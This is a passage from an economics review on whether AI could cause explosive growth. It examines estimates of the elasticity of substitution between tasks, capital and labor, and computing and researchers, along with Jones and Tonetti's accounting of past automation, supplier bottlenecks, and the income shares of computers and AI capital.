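The comparison is only illustrative, because the two papers define automation differently. Jones and Tonetti count every task that any machine does, including threshing grain with a combine harvester. Davidson and colleagues count only tasks that AI takes over from workers, so their share starts near zero. The starting share matters a great deal, because going from 5 to 6 percent automated lowers the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks by almost 20 percent. At 81 percent, lowering the ratio that much within a year would require automating another 3 percent of all tasks. By the Davidson definition, the speed condition could therefore be easy to meet at first. But AI would probably do too few tasks at that stage for the feedback to reach the threshold, and the condition would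 become harder to meet as the share rose.

The assumed 40 percent growth in AI labor may also be too low. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. If AI labor followed both trends, it would grow about tenfold a year. With σ at 0.5, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks would then have to fall by about two-thirds in a year, taking the automated share from 81 to 93 percent. If automation fell behind, more computing power would still raise output, but each addition would contribute less.

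In a strict explosion, AI labor becomes infinite at a finite date. The speed condition then requires the human share of tasks to approach zero by the same date. People would still do some tasks until then, so growth could take off before automation was complete, but automation would have to be nearly complete by the end. Jones and Tonetti also found that growth could explode in this intermediate case. A temporary period of 10 percent growth requires less automation, because it can end while people still do a substantial share of the work.

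### Whether automation could keep up

Automation could speed up if doing a task also produced data for training machines to do it. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), each task someone performs leaves data behind, such as a recording of an operation or the files from a legal case. Developers use the data to train machines. Once the machines are good enough, firms switch the task over to them, and the machines generate more data as they work.

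When σ is low, this process reaches even tasks with little data. The economy still needs those tasks when others become plentiful, so people and machines keep doing them and the data keep accumulating. If tasks were easy substitutes, production could shift toward the tasks that machines already did well, and machines might never learn the rest. Farboodi and colleagues show that automation eventually becomes complete if σ is no higher than 1/η, where η describes how strongly additional data raise a machine's productivity. Tasks that are gross complements always meet this condition.

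If the capital stock is fixed, the last stretch of automation is slow, because the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 20 percent in year 10, it would reach 10 percent in year 20 and 5 percent only in year 40. People would still do many tasks that machines could do, because computing power would be too expensive to use on them.

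When the economy can invest in more capital, however, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements, returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly. Data don't wear out, and they improve machines at tasks already automated and extend automation to new ones. Wages rise at first but stagnate in the long run.

In the model, therefore, complementarity alone does not prevent an explosion. But the model assumes that, with enough data, machines can become cheaper than people at any task. If no amount of data could teach a machine to comfort a patient with dementia, that task could still limit growth. The proof shows that the explosion happens at some finite date, but that date could be decades or centuries away. In a version where data from one task help with others, automation can spread quickly within a group of closely related sectors while people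 still do most of the work elsewhere. Rapid progress in software need not mean that construction or nursing will follow soon.

In *The Third Great Transition*, Galor (2026) instead proposes that growth takes off when AI becomes capable enough to innovate without people. He counts this as the third transition, after the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Until then, AI keeps improving, but its advances bring diminishing returns relative to the technological frontier, so AI capability and technological knowledge grow at the same rate and productivity growth can stay constant. After AI crosses the threshold, it improves itself, and the economy moves either to a much higher steady growth rate or to growth that keeps accelerating.

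In the σ = 1 version of the Davidson model, rising automation should push up growth well before the explosion threshold. In Galor's theory, however, growth could stay near 2 percent a year until AI can innovate by itself, so there might be no warning in the national accounts.

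## Estimates of how easily tasks substitute for one another

The cases for slow and fast growth both depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, yet very few economists have tried to measure it. They have produced thousands of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, and most of the evidence that σ is below 1 comes from those estimates.

### Capital and labor

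The capital-labor elasticity measures how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when relative costs change. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of using machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the response is too small to offset the higher wage, so labor's share of income rises.

The elasticity is hard to measure because technology changes along with prices. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent over a decade and machinery per worker rises by 20 percent. The elasticity could be 2, or it could be 0.5, with the rest of the increase due to new technology that needs more machinery at any wage. According to Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that records of output, inputs and their prices over time aren't enough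 to tell which explanation is right. Researchers also need either an assumption about how technology changed or price differences unrelated to technology.

Oberfield and Raval looked for such differences in local wages, using the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years, for 1987 to 2007. Within each census year, they compared plants in the same industry but in different commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market. They assumed that machines cost about the same everywhere. Plants facing 10 percent higher wages used roughly 3 to 5 percent more machinery per worker, so the elasticity for a single plant was 0.3 to 0.5. A local boom in manufacturing technology could push up wages, so they also made estimates using only wage differences they could trace to climate or to the growth of other industries nearby. The results hardly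 changed.

An economy can substitute more than any one plant can. Higher wages raise prices most at plants that use a lot of labor, and some customers switch to products from plants that use less. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model, the total elasticity is

$$e_{\text{total}} = (1-\chi)\, e_{\text{plant}} + \chi\, \varepsilon$$

where ε measures how readily customers switch and χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of machines and labor. If all plants use the same mix, χ is 0. If each plant uses only machines or only labor, χ is 1. Within the average manufacturing industry in 1987, the plant elasticity was about 0.43, χ was about 0.1, and the switching elasticity was about 2.9 after an allowance for materials. The formula then gives 0.68. For manufacturing as a whole, Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7.

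Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, studied 61 private industries in the United States from 1987 to 2021. He had no outside source of wage differences, so he assumed that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labor and materials are unrelated to one another. He then looked for the elasticity at which such changes would best reproduce how inputs and productivity had moved together, and found a value around one half. The evidence that the elasticity is below 1 is weaker than this estimate suggests. When Young held income shares at their averages in one version, 0.57 and 1.46 fitted the data equally well, and only the movement of the shares over time favored the lower value. He writes that trusting the precise estimates requires "restrictive articles of faith".

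The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), which collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the convenient Cobb-Douglas form look reasonable. But less precise estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that researchers favor positive and statistically significant results, since a noisy estimate has to be large to be significant. Correcting for this brought the average down to 0.5.

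Gechert and colleagues then calculated what the literature would imply if every study had used what they regard as the best methods. The result was 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval reaching up to 0.6. The second reduction depends mainly on their preference for comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, and for studies that use firms' demand for capital as well as labor. Both preferences are defensible, but another economist could reasonably stop at 0.5. In a second meta-analysis, which Young describes, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke examined 2,419 estimates for the United States alone and considered values from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible.

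Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) produced the best-known estimate above 1. According to Oberfield and Raval, the estimate was 1.25 and came from differences between countries in how the price of capital changed over time. It attracted attention because it could explain why labor's share of income had fallen in many countries. In that explanation, machines became cheaper, and firms bought so many of them that capital's share rose. With an elasticity below 1, cheaper machines would have raised labor's share, so the decline would need another explanation, such as automation or offshoring. Gechert and colleagues find that cross-country comparisons generally produce higher elasticities, and they cite work by Glover and Short that attributes the high estimate to bias.

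Taken together, these studies make a capital-labor elasticity below 1 likely. They do much less to establish whether it is 0.3 or 0.7.

### From the capital-labor elasticity to σ

Jones and Tonetti treat the capital-labor elasticity as an upper bound on σ because it also includes the effect of tasks switching from people to machines. The two elasticities would be equal if machines did a fixed set of tasks and people did the rest.

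Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and σ is 0.3. Firms shift toward tasks that machines already do, which raises machinery per worker by 3 percent. If they also automate a few more tasks, adding another 2 percent, an economist who observes only the total increase will estimate an elasticity of 0.5.

The more of this switching an estimate includes, the further it lies above σ. Oberfield and Raval's estimate probably includes a good deal, because local wage differences last for decades and plants in high-wage areas have had time to automate. Young's may include little. In his data, capital per unit of labor grew by 1.7 percent a year, while wages rose by only 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. With an elasticity of one half, the rise in relative wages explains only about a quarter of the growth in capital per unit of labor. Young attributes the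 rest to changes in technology, and suggests that these largely reflect tasks moving from people to machines. If he is right, his estimate of one half excludes most of the switching and is close to an estimate of σ itself.

Given this bound, a capital-labor elasticity above 1 does not prove that tasks are gross substitutes. Even if the elasticity were 1.25, as Karabarbounis and Neiman found, σ could still be 0.5, with automation accounting for the difference. A reliable estimate below 1 would show, within this model, that tasks are gross complements.

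An upper bound doesn't determine how far below it the true value lies. Jones and Tonetti justify their baseline σ of 0.3 partly by these estimates and partly by the falling share of national income that goes to computers. But a σ of 0.6 would also fit much of the capital-labor evidence, and it would change the results a great deal. In the earlier calculation, infinite productivity in cognitive work raised output by 19 percent when σ was 0.3, but the gain is 84 percent when σ is 0.6. If machines did 95 percent of the economy's work infinitely well, output would rise 3.6-fold with a σ of 0.3 and about 90-fold with a σ of 0.6.

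The bound applies to the average ease of substitution between the tasks that machines did and the tasks that people did when the data were collected. Oberfield and Raval's data come from American factories, and factory data can't show whether legal research can make up for a shortage of nursing.

### Occupations and tasks

A few economists have come closer to measuring σ by estimating how easily kinds of work substitute for one another. Many models set σ at 0.5. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes that value from a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who assumed it based on Humlum's (2019) estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues note that other estimates are above 1, such as that of Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), who also studied occupations.

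That is very little evidence for a number on which most of the models depend. We can't infer from three groups of occupations how easily the thousands of tasks within them substitute for one another. The two estimates also fall on opposite sides of 1, so they don't establish whether tasks are complements.

Occupational estimates may also be too high, for the same reason that capital-labor estimates are. If paralegals become cheaper relative to lawyers, a law firm may hire more paralegals, partly to do work that lawyers used to do. The occupations then look like close substitutes, even though the firm still needs every task done. So an occupational elasticity above 1 is compatible with a σ below 1, though no one knows how large the difference is in practice.

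Korinek and colleagues also use Humlum's estimate of 0.5 for something it does not measure. In their model, σ applies between separate performances of the same task, so a contract that AI reviews and another that a person reviews are complements too. This is partly reasonable, since reviewing one client's contract a thousand times does nothing for the next client.

Better estimates would need a large change in the cost of some tasks that did not affect other tasks, and such changes are rare. Estimates based on the sudden shift to remote work during the pandemic would make tasks look like closer substitutes than they are. Employers moved the tasks that were easiest to do remotely, which provides little evidence about the others, and government spending held up output at the same time.

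### AI and labor

Most of the capital in these studies consists of buildings and ordinary machinery. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian separates out the kinds of capital that most resemble AI. Using data for nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, Jerbashian estimates one elasticity for traditional capital and another for information technology combined with intellectual property, which includes software in the national accounts. Jerbashian finds that traditional capital is a gross complement to labor, while information technology and intellectual property together are a gross substitute for it.

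If AI resembles software more than a factory building, the low estimates for capital as a whole could understate how readily firms will replace people with AI. But Jerbashian's estimate is still an elasticity between capital and labor. σ could have stayed well below 1 if software replaced labor mainly by taking over tasks such as bookkeeping and typesetting. The result therefore weakens the upper-bound argument, because the bound is above 1 for this kind of capital, but it doesn't contradict complementarity between tasks.

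Researchers mostly assume a value for the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models developing economies, and its central parameter is the elasticity between AI and formal employment. The paper points out that Oberfield and Raval's estimates concern traditional capital. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, tries values from 1.5 to 10. He describes AI and labor as complements over part of that range because he uses the word for any case in which better AI raises wages, which can happen in his model with an elasticity well above 1. Two economists can therefore both call AI a complement to labor and disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

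### Computing power and researchers

Research on AI combines thinking with experiments, and experiments need computing power. The elasticity of substitution between the two affects whether AI could improve itself rapidly on existing hardware. If AI systems did all the thinking, the supply of thinking could grow enormously while computing power stayed fixed. With an elasticity below 1, the lack of computing power for experiments would soon limit progress. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, which implies that computing power would take the same share of research spending however cheap it became.

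Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research computing and employees at leading AI companies. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method resembles the one for capital and labor. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so they measured how much the companies increased research computing per employee in response. Each 1 percent rise in salaries relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58 percent rise in computing per employee, an elasticity that makes the two strong substitutes.

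Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments at the scale of the best current model instead of measuring raw computing power. As AI models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power, so a given amount of computing allows fewer of them. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments combine in fixed proportions.

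The two versions disagree because they measure the price of computing differently. Relative to a researcher's salary, a single calculation became far cheaper, but a full-scale experiment became more expensive because models grew faster than computing prices fell. Meanwhile, companies shifted spending from salaries to computing. That shift implies that computing is a substitute for labor if its relative price fell, and a complement if its relative price rose.

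The table shows how the estimates change with the sample and the method.

| Version | Elasticity, raw computing power | Elasticity, full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to isolate changes in salaries | 2.77 | 0.13 |

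Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar, but changing how they calculated computing prices lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. The finding that the two are substitutes therefore seems less secure than the first row suggests.

The second column has a more basic problem. AI companies rarely disclose how much computing power their research uses, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost a third as much as its training runs. They applied that ratio to every company and every year, which in effect assumes that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The headcounts are also rough, because they include sales and operations staff.

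The data for the first version are better, but if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left the elasticity unchanged. Instead, the elasticity fell to about zero. The choice between the versions depends on whether experiments on small models reliably predict what will work on large ones. If they do, good researchers can save a lot of computing power by testing ideas on small models, and the first version is closer to the truth. Otherwise, the second version is closer, because even a brilliant idea has to wait for a test that uses a lot of computing power.

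A single elasticity may also be too simple. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between computing power used to run experiments, to run AI researchers, and to train new models. A shortage of any of the three could slow progress, as could a shortage of people if AI agents can do only part of the research. Whitfill and Wu's data can't distinguish these cases. The data also end in 2024, and the estimates assume that people did all the thinking until then.

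### Objections to using these estimates for AI

One objection to applying these estimates to AI is that it differs from the machines in the data. In their literature review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the disagreement about the capital-labor elasticity to differences in method. They also doubt that an economy-wide figure reveals much about how AI will substitute for labor in a particular firm or industry.

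The objection is strong for the capital-labor elasticity. It is weaker for σ, which describes how tasks combine, regardless of who or what performs them. A hospital needs both diagnosis and nursing, whether a doctor or a computer makes the diagnosis. AI that could do far more tasks than earlier machines would raise the automated share without necessarily changing σ. But it could still make old estimates of σ misleading by making some tasks unnecessary, or by making a different set of tasks cheap, since nobody has measured the elasticity between those tasks and the remaining ones.

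Another objection is that substitution takes time. Oberfield and Raval followed individual plants over the years and found an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. Even the long-run figure leaves out inventions that high wages encourage. Oberfield and Raval show that including these inventions would move an elasticity that starts below 1 closer to 1, but never past it. That could still raise the ceiling on output a great deal. In the two-task example, the ceiling was twice the starting level at a σ of 0.5 and 512 times at 0.9. But some of those inventions would be machines that take over human tasks, which growth models already count as automation, so raising σ to allow for them would count the same change twice.

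The estimates also come from modest changes in prices, whereas AI could make some tasks thousands of times cheaper. σ is constant in the CES formula however much prices change, but there is no strong reason to believe this is true of the economy. Even if σ is constant within every firm, the economy-wide elasticity can fall steeply as one kind of task becomes cheap.

Oberfield and Raval's formula can show how, with machine tasks and human tasks in place of capital and labor. Suppose there are two kinds of firm, each with half of all sales. Machine tasks make up 70 percent of costs in one and 30 percent in the other, and σ is 0.5 inside each firm. Customers switch between the two products with an elasticity of 6, which is within the range Oberfield and Raval found for competing manufacturers. Then χ is 0.16, and the economy-wide elasticity between machine tasks and human tasks is about 1.4.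 An economist who measured this elasticity would conclude that tasks are gross substitutes and that machines could raise output without limit.

If machine tasks become cheaper relative to human ones, customers move to the firms that use more of them. Soon nearly all customers have moved, and the only remaining substitution is within firms. The elasticity drops to about 1.0 when machine tasks cost half as much, and to 0.53 when they cost a tenth as much. Output can never reach five times its starting level, because every firm still needs some human work.

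The measured elasticity can also start low and rise as machine tasks become cheaper, if firms can easily replace one task with another but customers don't see the products as alternatives. Whether it rises or falls, an estimate from small price changes may not hold for large ones. This equally weakens a measured σ of 0.5 as evidence for a permanent bottleneck and a measured σ above 1 as evidence against one.

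## What past automation and income shares show

Most elasticity estimates come from modest price differences, but much larger changes have occurred in the past. Machines have taken over a great deal of American work since 1950, and computing power has become vastly cheaper. If tasks are complements, changes that large should have measurably affected productivity and the division of income between workers and the owners of machines.

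### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past TFP growth came from automation. They began with Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data on US private business from 1950 to 2023. Over that period the effectiveness of labor, which is output per unit of labor adjusted for changes in the labor share, grew by 2.3 percent a year, while TFP grew by only 1.2 percent. Because TFP growth is the average of growth in the effectiveness of labor and of capital, weighted by their income shares, the effectiveness of capital must have fallen by about 1 percent a year.

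A unit of capital can appear to accomplish less even if every machine is getting better at its own work, because automation spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates labor on fewer. Young had already found the same pattern in industry data.

The next step is to separate better machines from better workers. Let $g_k$ be the average growth rate of how much of a task a unit of capital can do, and $g_\ell$ the same rate for labor. Everything else that raises productivity, such as better products or a better allocation of resources, grows at rate $g_z$. With $s_K$ as the capital share, Jones and Tonetti show that

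$$\text{TFP growth} = (g_z + g_\ell) + s_K\,(g_k - g_\ell)$$

The first term is how fast the economy would grow if machines improved no faster than people. The second is the extra growth from machines improving faster than people, which applies only to the part of the economy where machines do the work.

The equation has no term for the switch from people to machines because the switch itself adds nothing. Suppose software for reviewing contracts gradually gets cheaper until a review costs $29.99, compared with $30 for a lawyer. The firm saves one cent by switching. Most of the gain comes afterward, as the software keeps getting cheaper and the lawyer does not. Jones and Tonetti therefore say that zero is one correct answer to how much automation contributes, and they look for a definition that includes the later improvement.

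To split TFP growth between the two terms, they needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports, instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry. They first had it list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and people had to be able to do it in principle. They then had it estimate, about every ten years, what percentage of each task machines did, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

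By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

The last ingredient is an assumption that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks people keep. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, which suggests that machines will first take over tasks at which people are slow. When tasks are complements, the economy has to put a lot of labor into such tasks, so automating them frees a lot of workers. Given this assumption,

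$$g_z + g_\ell \;\le\; g_A - \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth in labor's effectiveness and $x$ is the automation rate. The fraction on the right is the growth that comes from concentrating labor on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, it is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year, which is slightly more than the whole 2.3 percent. So people and everything else together contributed about −0.1 percent a year at most. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

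The low figure for people excludes gains from rising education, which the BLS data already count as labor input. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a college graduate today, working without a computer, would not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than one from 1950.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. With σ below 1, the machines' output would have become so cheap that the capital share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42 percent. With so small a share, further improvements in machines would have added little to overall growth. TFP growth would have been about 1 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

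The table gives the results for all six sectors. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improved than people, in percentage points a year. Both the machine advantage and the last column are lower bounds.

| Sector | Automation frozen in | TFP growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Machine advantage | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
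| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and other publishing | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The loss depends on how long the freeze lasts, which is the main reason it is so much larger for private business than for most single industries. Jones and Tonetti compare this to measuring how much economic growth comes from new firms. Apple contributed almost nothing in its first year, but if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new, new firms account for nearly all growth. Balsinde (2026) puts automation's contribution at "around half" in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave that February. That is close to the results for retail and software since 1987, but well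 below the result for private business.

The computer industry is an exception. It had by far the fastest productivity growth and the fastest automation, yet it would have lost only a fifth of its growth in the freeze. Up to 9 of its 12.8 points came from the other term, which includes better products. For example, a factory that makes a faster chip with the same machines and workers has raised its productivity without automating anything.

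The 87 percent figure also relies on the assumption that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same pace and changed nothing else. If they couldn't have automated any more tasks, they would presumably have put more effort into helping people do the remaining ones, and the loss would have been smaller. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this and present the freeze as a way to account for past growth.

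### How much depends on ChatGPT and on σ

These results come from Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft, the latest version, which they still label preliminary. In their January draft, the baseline σ was 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the headline results were quite different. The table combines the checks for private business from both drafts.

| σ | Automation rate | Growth from people and everything else (at most) | Machine advantage (at least) | TFP growth lost in the freeze (at least) |
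|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as estimated | 0.7% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 0.1 | as estimated | 0.4% | 2.2 | 57% |
| 0.3 | as estimated | −0.1% | 3.6 | 87% |
| 0.5 | as estimated | −0.9% | 6.2 | 134% |
| 0.75 | as estimated | −4.3% | 15.8 | 284% |
| 0.3 | half | 1.1% | 0.1 | not reported |
| 0.5 | half | 0.7% | 1.2 | 45% |

A loss of more than 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. That is possible in principle, but only if people became worse at their work, or the economy became worse at allocating resources, over seventy years. With σ at 0.75, the combined decline would be 4.3 percent a year, enough to reduce the starting level by about 95 percent by 2023. That is implausible, so either σ is lower than 0.75 or ChatGPT's estimate of automation is too high.

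This reasoning gives a rough upper limit on σ. If people and everything else did not get worse on balance, $x/(1-\sigma)$ can't exceed 2.3 percent. With ChatGPT's automation rate of 1.7 percent, σ can then be at most about 0.26, slightly below the March baseline. With half that rate, the limit rises to 0.63. The accounting therefore supports a very low σ only if the automation estimate is about right.

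The machine advantage also depends most on the automation estimate. At the baseline σ, halving the automation rate cuts the advantage from 3.6 points to 0.1. The guaranteed loss from the freeze would then be no more than about 3 percent of TFP growth. A modest change in the answers is enough to halve the rate. This would happen if machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 64 percent in 2023, instead of 81 percent. It is hard to be sure which of those figures is right, because that depends on judging what counts as a task and how much of "management of the factory" machines now do.

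An error in the labor-cost assumption would distort the estimate just as much. If the tasks that machines took over used half as much labor as the average human task, each would have freed half as many workers, and the machine advantage would again be about 0.1.

The measurement seems rough. In the published prompt for the motor vehicle industry, Jones and Tonetti tell the model to consider what fraction of farms have automated each task, which is evidently left over from the prompt for agriculture. In the January draft, they call the use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link' in our results". They plan to refine the prompts and repeat the exercise many times, which would show how much the answers vary between runs. To find errors that the model makes every time, they would also need estimates from people who know the industries.

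The exercise also assumes that tasks are complements, so it can't test whether they are. With σ above 1, freezing automation would have done far less harm, because the improving machines could have made up for the tasks they didn't do. The accounting does provide a consistent explanation of where growth came from if tasks are complements, and a benchmark for AI. As long as income shares hold steady, output per worker grows as fast as labor's effectiveness. On the baseline numbers, growth of 10 percent a year would require machines to take over about 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly four times the average pace since 1950. Even in the computer industry, the rate was only 4.2 percent. The economy-wide pace has slowed slightly since 2000, although it has risen considerably in software.

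### Uneven progress among suppliers

Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) suggest in *Bottlenecks* that uneven technological progress is part of the reason American productivity growth has been disappointing since the 1970s, despite rapid advances in electronics and information technology. A better car needs better batteries, drivetrains and tires as well as better software and sensors. Because these parts are complements, batteries that lag behind the rest become a bottleneck and make progress in the other parts worth less.

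If this is right, an industry should do worse when its suppliers progress at very different rates than when they all progress at the average of those rates. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this on 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007, using five-year periods. For each industry, they calculated the average TFP growth of its suppliers and the variance, which measures how widely their growth rates differed. They weighted each supplier by its share of the industry's spending on inputs.

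Industries improved faster when their suppliers did. But among industries whose suppliers improved at the same average rate, TFP grew more slowly where that rate varied more between suppliers. Doubling the variance was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less TFP growth. Progress among the slowest tenth of suppliers also helped more than the same progress elsewhere, as one would expect if those suppliers were holding the industry back.

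The variance across manufacturing industries had roughly tripled since the early 1970s. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if it had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007. They call such estimates "suggestive but far from definitive".

A shock that hits an industry and its suppliers together could also produce this correlation. To guard against this, they predicted American suppliers' progress from productivity growth in the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and the results were similar. They also found that slow growth in an industry was not associated with uneven progress among its suppliers in later years, which makes a spurious correlation less likely. Inventors in a field also patent less when the fields they build on advance unevenly. The relationship remains when computers and electronics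 are excluded, but the estimate is much less precise, so much of the evidence comes from the same history of computing that Jones cites.

This is good evidence for weak links of some kind, but it doesn't provide a value for σ. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the elasticity between inputs in production is exactly 1. The complementarity is in innovation, where an industry needs advances from many suppliers before it can make its own. An economist could therefore accept their result and still believe that σ in production is close to 1.

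The bottlenecks they identify include pharmaceutical preparations, electronic connectors and printed circuit assembly, which are also not cases of work that only people can do. These industries held others back because their technology improved slowly, and AI might speed up that improvement. Lithium-ion batteries removed one such bottleneck and made mass-produced electric cars possible. A breakthrough in a lagging industry can raise growth in many others, so complementarity slows growth while progress is uneven but can speed it up when lagging industries catch up.

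### The share of income that goes to computers

A more direct test of σ uses the price of computers. As computers get cheaper, their share of income should grow if σ is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

In Jones and Tonetti's chart of US private business, the share of income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. It then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computers had spread into nearly every workplace. They think that complementarity predicts this pattern and that it may be very informative about AI.

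The fall in computers' income share from 4.3 to 3.0 percent is evidence against a σ above 1, but it is too small to fit easily with a σ as low as 0.3. If computers did the same tasks throughout, their share would change in proportion to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. Suppose computing became ten times cheaper after 2000, which is a cautious figure. The share would then have fallen to about 0.9 percent with σ at 0.3, or 1.4 percent with σ at 0.5. The actual fall implies a σ of about 0.84, or 0.92 if computing became a hundred times cheaper.

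Computers took over new tasks during this period, which raises their share and could have offset most of the effect of falling prices. That probably also explains the rise in the late 1990s, when firms were putting computers to new uses very quickly. A σ of 0.3 therefore fits the chart if computers took over enough new tasks. But without a separate measure of those tasks, we can't tell from the chart whether σ was low and there was a lot of automation, or σ was just below 1 and there was little. The two cases imply very different ceilings on output.

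The test also depends on whether software is counted with computers. The BLS series covers information processing equipment, which apparently excludes software. But computers need software to work, so income could have moved from hardware to software while their combined share held steady or rose. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) reports that the income share of software-related assets has been rising. It also reports that making and using software accounted for about half of American labor productivity growth, although the industries that produce software make up only about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy. If the combined share of hardware and software has risen, the test becomes ambiguous instead of favoring complementarity, because automating new tasks can raise the share at any σ.

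### Whether the data-center boom has reversed the decline

Jones and Tonetti's chart uses a BLS release from December 2024, which predates much of the recent spending on AI data centers. In May 2026, Jones was still presenting the decline as evidence of weak links.

Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025. If a chip has to earn 40 percent of its purchase price each year to cover its rapid loss of value and give investors a return, the chips sold in 2025 would earn about $72 billion a year. If they were all in the United States, that would be about 0.3 percent of the income of the private business sector, which produces more than $20 trillion a year. Many of the chips are elsewhere, but this estimate also leaves out the rest of the equipment in a data center. At that rate, four or five years of chip purchases would undo the fall from 4.3 to 3.0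 percent, assuming that the chips lasted that long and that other computers' share held steady. So the decline may well have stopped, and a few more years of rising investment could reverse it.

The share would be strong evidence of a σ above 1 only if it kept rising after AI had stopped spreading to new tasks. A reversal would not show that tasks are gross substitutes, because the share also rose in the late 1990s and then fell for two decades.

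### Two indicators for AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking AI capital separately, using its share of income and its rental price. They define AI capital as the software, data and computing power that together make up a working AI system. The national accounts record these under several categories. The rental price is the cost of using a unit of this capital for a year, whether a firm rents or owns it.

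The two indicators are more informative together than apart. In a simple CES model with only AI capital and labor,

$$\ln\frac{s_{AI}}{s_L} = \text{constant} + (e-1)\,\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where $s_{AI}$ and $s_L$ are the income shares of AI capital and labor, $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the rental price and $e$ is the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labor. If the rental price halves relative to wages and $e$ is 0.5, AI's income falls by about 30 percent relative to labor's. If $e$ is 1.5, it rises by about 40 percent. As with other capital, $e$ includes the effect of AI taking over new tasks, so it can be above 1 when σ is well below 1.

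Bontadini and colleagues estimated the price from the launch prices of 21 leading AI models from March 2023 to March 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. The price of a million tokens, averaged over input and output, fell from $45 for GPT-4 to $21 for the leading models three years later. The fitted trend is a decline of 24.5 percent a year, but prices varied so much across models that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 46 percent decline to a 6 percent rise.

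A token from a 2026 model is also worth more than one from GPT-4. Bontadini and colleagues therefore divide each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. The adjusted price falls by 38.5 percent a year, with an interval from 14 to 56 percent.

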